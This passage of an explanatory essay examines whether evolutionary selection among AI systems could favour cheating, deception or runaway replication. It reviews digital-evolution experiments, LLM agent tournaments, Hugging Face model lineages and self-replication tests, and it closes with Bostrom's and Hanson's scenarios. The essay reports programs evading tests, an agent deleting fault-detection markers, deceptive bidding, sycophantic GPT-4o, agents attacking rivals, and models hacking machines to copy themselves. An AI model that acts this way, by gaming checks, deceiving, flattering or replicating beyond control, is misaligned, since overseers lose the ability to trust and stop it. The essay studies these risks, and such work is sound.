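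These accounts assume much less about the AIs than Hendrycks's does. The harm would come from what companies and states reward, and it could occur even if every agent were obedient. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise warns that AIs which each serve their own users can still come into conflict if the users' interests differ, and that a group of agents may have goals or abilities that no single member has. But some of the change would not be due to selection. A government might replace its clerks with AI to save money, even if no rival state had gained by doing so, and in the Price equation that change counts as transmission. Selection matters more for whether the government could later reverse the decision without losing out to rival states.

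The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the discussion of Critch's post that the story depends largely on AI systems failing to serve the people they work for. Companies without workers would still have owners who don't want to suffocate, and if their AIs were honest and capable, they would warn the owners in time. This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice, but a weaker reason to expect that people would act. An owner may gain more from one company's pollution than they lose by breathing a small share of it, even though all owners would be better off if every company stopped. Governments usually deal with such problems by setting limits for everyone, but this would be harder if a country that refused the limits could quickly outgrow the rest. People who own no shares would also have to rely on governments that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

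## What have experiments with evolving programs shown?

Researchers have let computer programs evolve since about 1990, first tiny machine-code programs and more recently agents built on language models. These experiments can help show whether selection produces cheats and parasites as readily as Hendrycks's argument suggests. Their main weakness is that the researchers must decide how the programs reproduce and what they can do to one another, and those decisions often determine the outcome.

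### Tierra and Avida

In 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a system he had created. He wrote a program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", that only copied itself, and let it multiply in a shared block of computer memory. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and when the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old programs to make room. Ray set no task and offered no rewards.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had no copying code of their own and ran their neighbours' code instead, which Tierra allowed. Programs that resisted these parasites then spread, and some later ones used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

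Parasites need hosts, which limits how far they can spread. Suppose copying time depends only on length. A parasite of length 45 then copies itself about 1.8 times as fast as a host of length 80, but only when it finds a host nearby. If it finds one in fewer than 56% of its attempts, it leaves fewer copies than a host. If its chance of finding a host equals the hosts' share of the population, and parasites don't slow their hosts down, parasites level off at about 44% of the population.

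Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written ancestor. But it gives programs more running time if they perform extra calculations (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). In 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. Their hardest task was to compare two binary numbers and report which digits matched. Programs evolved this ability in 23 of 50 populations when simpler logical operations were also rewarded with running time. In another 50 populations, where the simpler operations were not rewarded, no program evolved it. Selection can therefore build complex abilities in small steps, but here it did so only when the researchers rewarded the simpler steps too.

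### Passing the test without doing the work

In 2020, the computer scientist Joel Lehman and many colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, a researcher wanted simulated creatures that moved quickly, and got tall ones that fell over. In another, a system for repairing a faulty sorting program produced a version that returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contained nothing out of order.

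The most worrying story comes from Avida, where Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop mutations from speeding up copying. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying sped up anyway, because some programs had evolved to recognize the test's distinctive inputs and not copy themselves there. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of inputs as the main environment, but this only partly helped. Some programs evolved to only sometimes perform the calculations that sped up their copying, so they could still pass the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

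These programs spread because the measure of success differed from what the researcher wanted, and none of them understood that it was cheating. Lehman and his colleagues collected the stories because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often this happens.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida begin with a program that can already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether such programs could arise without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions, and gave them no task or score. In each round they joined programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it in two again. Since the instructions could copy bytes, a program could change itself or overwrite its partner.

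Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Most replicators must have come from programs rewriting themselves and one another, because chance rarely produced one at the start. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, whereas a working replicator planted at the start took over within that time in 22% of runs. If replicators that arose by chance did equally well, at most about 1.4% of the random starting sets of programs contained one (0.3% ÷ 22%).

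Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. Even a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none. Yet replicators often spread quickly when the researchers planted them in either version of SUBLEQ, so the difficulty was in producing the first one.

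In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave the programs in the soup formulas to calculate. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a different formula. Programs that gave correct answers for three test inputs had a 70–100% chance of interacting with another program, depending on how quickly they ran. The rest had a 30% chance. Correct answers only made interaction more likely, so a program still needed its own copying code to spread.

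The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. They overwrote programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used a processor instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which needed only a few bytes and left room for other code. The number of solved tasks then recovered and grew. The compact replicators spread even without tasks, because mutations broke them less often, but they spread much faster with tasks.

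As in Avida, harder abilities depended on easier ones. When Cicala and colleagues gave an entire population a single difficult formula, the population usually failed to solve it, and partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help. Linking groups that had different formulas did help, because solutions to easy formulas could spread to groups with harder ones. The best results came when about 5% of interactions were with a partner drawn from the whole population.

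In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently when tested. During a test, one of the processor's registers (a small storage location) held the input, which was usually above zero, whereas during interactions it always held zero. These programs checked the register and stopped early if it wasn't zero, which saved running time in the test without interfering with copying elsewhere. They still gave correct answers, so this wasn't cheating, but it shows that selection can produce test-specific behaviour even in a 32-byte program that is far too simple to understand what a test is.

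In a final comparison, the researchers did the copying themselves. Programs then solved more of the harder tasks because they could use all their space for calculation and were copied exactly. This favours the breeder's approach, at least where the breeder can define a right answer precisely.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) extends this work to neural networks. In the paper, a language model writes a "genome" that builds and trains another model, which then outputs the genome for the next generation, with occasional mutations. Selection improved replication, and over longer lineages it shaped the parts of the genome that affected success while the other parts drifted. A model that copies its weights directly could switch mutation off. That would preserve a successful design but end the lineage's own evolution, and a rival that could still adapt might then do better if the environment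 changed.

### Generosity across generations

Language-model agents can adopt strategies far more complex than copying bytes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, one agent in each pair decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last donation, how generous that donation's recipient had been in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit an agent only through its reputation.

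The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran it five times for each of three models:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** agents developed strong cooperation in three runs.
- **Gemini 1.5 Flash** agents changed little on average. Cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed.
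- **GPT-4o** agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs.

The three successful Claude groups gave away 50–54% of their resources on average in the first generation, while the two unsuccessful ones gave away 44% and 47%. Cooperation may fail when initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs aren't enough to establish this.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to reduce the recipient's by twice as much. This option somewhat increased the final wealth of Claude agents, who punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

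It is unclear how much of this came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this bias caused much of the trend. A control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used in their market experiment would help. They replaced agents at random, so any consistent trend in that control had to come from the rewriting of prompts.

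### How long a relationship lasts

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments of a repeated version of the game. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing.

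Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, better-scoring strategies gained copies and worse-scoring ones lost them. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows three tournaments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The expected points are for a match against a "grim trigger" opponent, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on. As in the tournaments, the match lasts at most 30 rounds.

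| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When matches were likely to continue, retaliation outweighed the gain from defecting, and both models mostly cooperated. When three-quarters of matches ended after one round, Gemini defected almost every time and grew to more than two-thirds of the population, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out. With these payoffs, defecting against a grim trigger scores better than cooperating only if the chance that the match ends after each round exceeds 50%. The experimenters set that chance, and their choice largely determined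 whether ruthlessness spread.

In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini and OpenAI's model in one population with two other strategies and set the chance of ending at 10%. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves. Gemini went from four copies to six, Claude from four to five, and OpenAI's model from four to three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and they squared the differences in relative score to strengthen selection. The models never changed, so selection could only make existing behaviour more or less common. Other researchers gave retaliation much more time to work in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), where language models wrote strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds.

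### Agents that fight, bid and reproduce

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they needed energy to stay alive. Agents could gather energy, share it, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt listed these actions but set no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially.

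In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more in reach. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of trials. Two Claude models and GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence that the models learned survival instincts from human writing. But the effect of that one sentence suggests a tendency less stable than an instinct. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. Every agent of a given model, including offspring, had the same instructions, so the experiment's design gave selection no inherited differences to act on.

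The kind of competition also affects how often agents attack. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents faced moderate pressure to survive. They disappeared when all agents survived but had to compete for mates.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) reports that evolution among agents favors deception. Six language models bid for contracts, and a client chose between bids it could not check. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its strategy. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 84–94% to 90–98%, and the share of turns containing deception rose for all six models.

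This is weak evidence about evolution. The agents revised their strategies only once, and no agent left more successors than another, so the change again came from transmission rather than selection. Most agents were also deceptive from the start. The client could not remember or punish past lies, which removed the main reasons a real supplier has to be honest. Even so, Gemini won every contract after the researchers told it to make its strategy more honest, although it still made some false claims.

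Other rules produce the opposite trend. *CoopEval* (2026) gave language models mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, such as contracts, then simulated a population in which models with better results became more common. Cooperative outcomes rose to 90–100%.

Current language models may also be a poor guide to what long selection would produce. In the standard evolutionary model used by *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), raising the stakes made unconditional defection more common under all 80 combinations of settings. Taken together, the language models defected unconditionally less often as stakes rose, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The models' behaviour came from training, and many generations of selection could change it, which is a reason for caution about both the cooperative and the aggressive results.

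### Improving code to a fixed standard

Some systems use variation and selection to produce better software. *T-GADE* (2026) describes several, including FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a computer runs and scores them. Promptbreeder evolves both prompts and the instructions for changing them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, works in a similar way. Language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the better versions become the basis for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best-known earlier method of this kind needed. A program could succeed only by scoring well on a measure people had chosen, and for the matrix problem they could check the answer exactly.

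The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is the system of self-rewriting coding agents that Boudry regarded as selective breeding. It keeps an archive of earlier agents and picks parents from it, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agents modified themselves using the same coding skills they were improving, so gains could help produce further gains.

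Its developers also tried to breed out a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the developers used to detect the fault. As in Lehman's stories, people controlled reproduction completely and still got something they didn't want. But they noticed the problem and could discard the agent.

### Does selfish replication reliably produce cheats?

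In these experiments, cheating spreads when programs can benefit from something without contributing to it and aren't penalized for doing so. Tierra's parasites depended on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Avida normally keeps each program's memory private, which prevents that kind of parasitism. In the digital soups, programs can reproduce only by overwriting, and so destroying, their neighbours.

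Selection for individual success can also favour generosity. Vallinder and Hughes kept the richest agents and gave no bonus for kindness, yet cooperation grew in most of the Claude runs. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, without the earlier ones in the chain, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that selection favours cheating when cheaters gain from it and go unpunished. Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition creating such conditions for AI agents and keeping people from changing them. Counting the experiments that produced cheating or cooperation can't show whether this would happen, because researchers often choose a set-up to make one or the other possible.

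An experiment in a more open setting would be more informative. *OpenLife* (2026) ran six language-model agents for about twelve weeks with lasting memory, internet access and a budget they depended on to keep running. The agents became more distinct from one another, and one earned the project's first outside income. But *OpenLife* doesn't report whether some agents left more successors than others, so it doesn't test what selection would favour in that setting.

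## How far do today's AI systems meet the conditions?

AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, new ones resemble the ones they came from, and people copy some far more than others. But people still do almost all the copying, and the clearest trends in the available data come from developers altering models rather than from some models leaving more successors than others.

### Variation and inheritance

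The best record of AI lineages comes from Hugging Face, where developers publish models that others can download and modify. Developers often state which model they started from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses this information to draw family trees from data on the 1.86 million models on the site. Many descendants are fine-tunes, which have had further training on new data. Others are quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own.

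Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the labels that describe each model, such as its task, licence and languages. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But labels also changed quickly. About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task.

These changes mostly went in consistent directions. Licences changed from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent model's terms. Models that supported many languages had descendants that supported only English. Documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and the pages for about 30% of derived models included a notice that the text was automatically generated.

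Siblings in the Hugging Face data also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which suggests that they tended to change in the same ways. Random changes would have the opposite effect. If a parent has 100 traits and two offspring each change ten at random, each still shares 90 traits with the parent, but the two share only about 81 with each other. If both make the same ten changes, they share all 100 with each other and 90 with the parent.

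Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to environmental pressures, such as a large market for English-language products. Such pressures probably exist, but they could work entirely through developers' decisions about what to change in a model. That would be transmission rather than selection, and licences would shift in the same way even if models under every licence had equally many descendants. To detect selection, researchers would need to compare how many descendants models with different traits have.

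Rapid change makes it harder for selection to preserve a trait. If 15% of a model's offspring lost a trait in each generation and none regained it, models with the trait would need about 1.18 times as many offspring as other models to keep it from dying out. At 23%, they would need about 1.3 times as many. The two percentages are average rates for licences and tasks, and other traits may be much more stable.

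Most lineages are also short. The data contain 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, but only 40,922 cases where the parent was also a fine-tune. So about 79% of the fine-tunes were one generation from the start of their recorded line. Some lines reached nearly 40 generations, but in most lines selection has had little time to accumulate changes.

The labels are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and the data do not show whether a tendency to deceive passes from a model to its fine-tunes. The data also exclude models with private weights, including many of the most capable.

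### What gets a model copied

Reproduction on Hugging Face is extremely unequal. The 191,072 fine-tunes form almost 120 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent), an average of about 1,250 siblings each, so a small number of parents must account for a large share of the offspring. The model with the most offspring generates images, while the most downloaded model detects explicit images, so a model can lead on one measure of fitness but not on another.

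Users can run quantized models on cheaper machines, which helps a design spread. But developers seldom build new models from quantized ones, so quantization increases the number of copies in use much more than it affects the next generation of models.

Benchmark results help companies win customers, and developers also train models directly to score well on tasks. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents Paul Christiano's case that this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He says models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. This resembles what happened in Avida, where programs evolved to pass Ofria's test without losing the trait he wanted to remove. Training is transmission, not selection, but if customers choose models by their scores, selection will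 favour the same behaviour.

Users' approval can favour flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had weakened a check on flattery. It also said that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Approval therefore helped both to create the flattering version and to persuade OpenAI to release it. OpenAI withdrew the update because the flattery was blatant, and it might not have noticed a milder case.

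Users' attachment to a model can also keep it in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they thought of the old model as a friend. GPT-4o was much like the charming AI Hendrycks had imagined two years earlier. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, but the protests only delayed its removal, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

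Such attachments could become a stronger influence. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Most of these users may not care which model they use, but a company that wants to retire a popular companion will have to consider the ones who do.

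### Copying without people

Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that AISI still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

RepliBench, one of AISI's sets of tests, separately measures the skills a model needs to replicate, including obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI says that a model that fails these tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail at the whole process. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

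In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working AI there. The target computers were deliberately easy to break into and had no active defences. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, copied the published weights of Qwen3.5-122B.

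| Model | Runs | Refused | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
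| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Refusals greatly lowered the success rates of some other models, but they would be a weak safeguard in a population that spread by itself. A copy that refuses to replicate leaves no successors, so selection would favour copies that don't refuse.

A population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts would therefore need more than three attempts before it is removed. In one version of the experiment, each new copy also had to start the next attempt, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in two of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need more than 16 attempts. Most real computers are also better defended than those in the experiment.

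In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread without human help from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. Air and colleagues had prepared a vulnerable machine for each step, so the demonstration shows that short generations are possible but not that an agent could sustain them on the open internet.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study from October, suggests that self-replicating AI might not need expensive hardware. The study looked at cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests, which left out some security steps, according to The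 Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Zhou and Freeman expected such a population to take days to double, and said it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. But if defenders removed half of the copies every three days, the population would not grow.

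Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the possibility was reasonable to consider but nobody yet knew how likely it was. Her view seems the fairest, because tests of ability can't show how often anyone would release such a model or how quickly defenders would respond.

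Evolution also requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on when they replicate. In the demonstration with four machines, each copy of Qwen received the same weights and instructions, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. A population on household devices would probably begin to vary in its instructions or memories rather than its weights, since retraining a model takes much more computing power than running it.

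It is less clear whether models would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable group of computers. AISI found no spontaneous attempts in its tests, so the tendency may depend heavily on the situation.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports several incidents in 2026 in which agents took actions during evaluations that their operators had not intended. These were failures of control, but the known cases don't amount to independent reproduction. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic said that none of the models in its own incidents had tried to copy itself or pursued a goal of its own. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes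 breaking out of a test environment, which has happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October.

Little had changed by December. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says that engineers had so far contained incidents by switching models off. Agents still struggled to get lasting access to servers, which usually requires payment and sometimes proof of identity. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that unauthorised copying might be more likely inside an AI company, where servers and software for running powerful models are already in place. Agents there would not have to pay for servers, but the company would still own the machines and could turn them off.

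### AI that helps build its successors

An AI could also gain influence over reproduction without escaping, by building the next model. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

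These figures all come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who led the work. They also measure activity better than results. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress that it can attribute to AI, so progress evidently hasn't kept up with the eightfold increase in code. Much of the extra code may do little to improve the next model, or progress may depend more on things that code can't speed up, such as the supply of computing power.

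The work could still create a new form of inheritance. A model that writes training code or prepares data for its successor can influence that successor even if it passes on none of its weights. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, observes that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. This would matter most if a model passed on tendencies that its developers didn't notice. For example, a flaw in how a model judges answers could reappear in a successor trained on its judgements.

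According to AISI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Claude does much of the research work, but Anthropic decides which version to train further, release or withdraw. That could change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's warning that each version of Claude could be built by the one before it, without human involvement. Christiano expects automating AI research to bring much faster gains within a year or two.

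### Breeder or ecosystem?

The breeder scenario describes AI in late 2026 much better than the ecosystem scenario does. Companies decide which of their own models to train and release, and people do most of the modifying and copying of published models. No known population of AI agents reproduces independently and persists despite efforts to remove it.

There are many breeders, though, as Müller and colleagues point out. AISI cites estimates that published models are only four to eight months behind private ones. If a published model can do something dangerous, its developer can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. One careless or malicious person could then start a population of AI agents that nobody controls, even if every leading company kept its own models secure.

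An agent's escape would be serious, but it would not by itself show that an ecosystem had formed. The sign of an ecosystem would be a population that meets Lewontin's conditions and sustains itself over many generations without anyone's help. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a UN scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. One runaway agent could meet that definition without leaving any descendants.

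Investigators could check for selection by collecting copies of an AI agent at different times and comparing their weights, instructions and memories. Suppose 1% of the copies in the first sample hid from a common security program, and 40% did a month later. It would be evidence of selection if the hiding copies had survived removal more often and their descendants had inherited the trick. If many unrelated copies had worked out the trick separately, or someone had sent all of them the same update, the change would be due mainly to transmission.

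A similar change could happen inside a company, without any AI escaping, if AI systems chose which successors to train and deploy and people no longer judged those choices or could no longer reverse them. How often people reject an AI's proposed successor, and whether the rejected version then stays out of use, would be better signs of this than the share of code that AI writes, which is a poor indicator.

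Waiting for proof of an evolving population before acting would be risky, because such a population could be hard to eradicate. Quillette points out that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Yet as models have improved at self-replication, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

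## What would a future left to competition look like?

If nobody controlled which minds spread, competition would shape civilisation. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Under his definition, such a future could be good or bad.

His historical example is farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than the people they displaced, so most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice. But farming also led to cities, writing and modern medicine, so competition can make life worse for a very long time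 and still eventually improve it.

Bostrom's 2004 paper warns against counting on that. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point with three fish. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which can then create a big fish that will eat it. The middle-sized fish has good reason to be glad of the process that produced it, but also to stop that process before it produces the big fish.

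Recent history is also a poor guide because people don't reproduce as fast as they could. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, gives growth rates of about 3% a year for the world economy and 1% for the population, so average income was doubling roughly every 35 years. He thinks this rise in income could not last if conditions stayed fixed for long enough, because people who wanted large families would become more common. The Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, average nine children per woman. Assadi adds that technology has been changing too fast for selection to spread the customs and institutions that work best. If progress slows, selection could have time to do so.

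### Minds that hand over their functions

Bostrom's two scenarios start with emulations, which he calls uploads. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", emulations buy mental services from one another. One hands its arithmetic to a specialist module that does it better, later hires a language module, and finally hires an executive module to make its decisions. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread. Emulations that prefer to think for themselves may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they lose business to those that outsource.

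Competition could eventually produce systems far cleverer than any person, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to companies, which we value only for what they do for people. A company with no employees, owners or customers might still make money, but nobody would benefit. He doesn't mind if machines replace biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

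Modules might instead need to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind, though Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this. Human minds evolved in brains that can't copy a useful part or connect it directly to someone else's brain, and the best design could be very different without those limits.

The major transitions in evolution partly support his scenario, since parts of a larger organism tend to become simpler. But when single cells joined to form animals, the cells lost their independence and some of the animals gained minds. Outsourcing might similarly move consciousness to a larger system instead of ending it.

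### All work and no play

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds remain conscious but do little except dull, repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm. These tastes could be a handicap in an economy where rivals never stop working.

Play might survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail is useless for most purposes, but only a healthy bird can grow and carry one, so peahens can use it to judge a male's health, which they can't easily check directly. Art and humour may have spread among humans for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that their role as display would be enough to preserve these activities. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce by copying. They could also hire auditors to inspect their abilities directly. And some displays have no value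 in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

Bostrom calls agents that remain conscious and keep such interests "eudaemonic". If they lose to pure fitness-maximisers, they could die out, or they could only own a shrinking share of a growing total wealth. Suppose both kinds start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. The fitness-maximisers reinvest everything, while the eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their earnings on enjoyment, so their wealth grows by 4%. After 200 years, the eudaemonic agents' share has fallen from 50% to 13%, but they are about 2,500 times richer than at the start. After 500 years, their share is below 1%.

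Bostrom would call even this a disaster because the fitness-maximisers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. This argument applies only to resources the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have obtained. He accepts that the eudaemonic agents might benefit from productive neighbours, as people benefit from other species.

Bostrom also gives three reasons why the eudaemonic agents might not keep what they have. Richer rivals could steal their property or influence the laws. Some of their descendants might lose interest in play. Even if only one in a thousand lost it in each generation, and none regained it, only 37% would still have it after 1,000 generations. And although many people might want such agents to exist in the distant future, each would prefer that someone else pay for it. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that rewards eudaemonic traits.

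### Workers who can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) works out how copying would affect wages. He imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. It needs no childhood or training, so it can start work immediately. She and her copies keep agreeing to new copies until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of her.

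Suppose the wage is 100/√N dollars an hour when there are N workers, and a copy of an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run. With 100 workers the wage is $10, so a new copy earns ten times its cost. Copying continues until the wage falls to $1, at 10,000 workers. A human who needs $5 an hour can't live on wages once there are more than 400 workers.

Owners of capital do much better. If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, total output is 200√N dollars an hour, with half going to workers as wages and half to the owners of land, buildings and machines.

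| Workers | Hourly wage | Income of all owners per hour | Income from 0.1% of the capital | Left to all workers after running costs, if all are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
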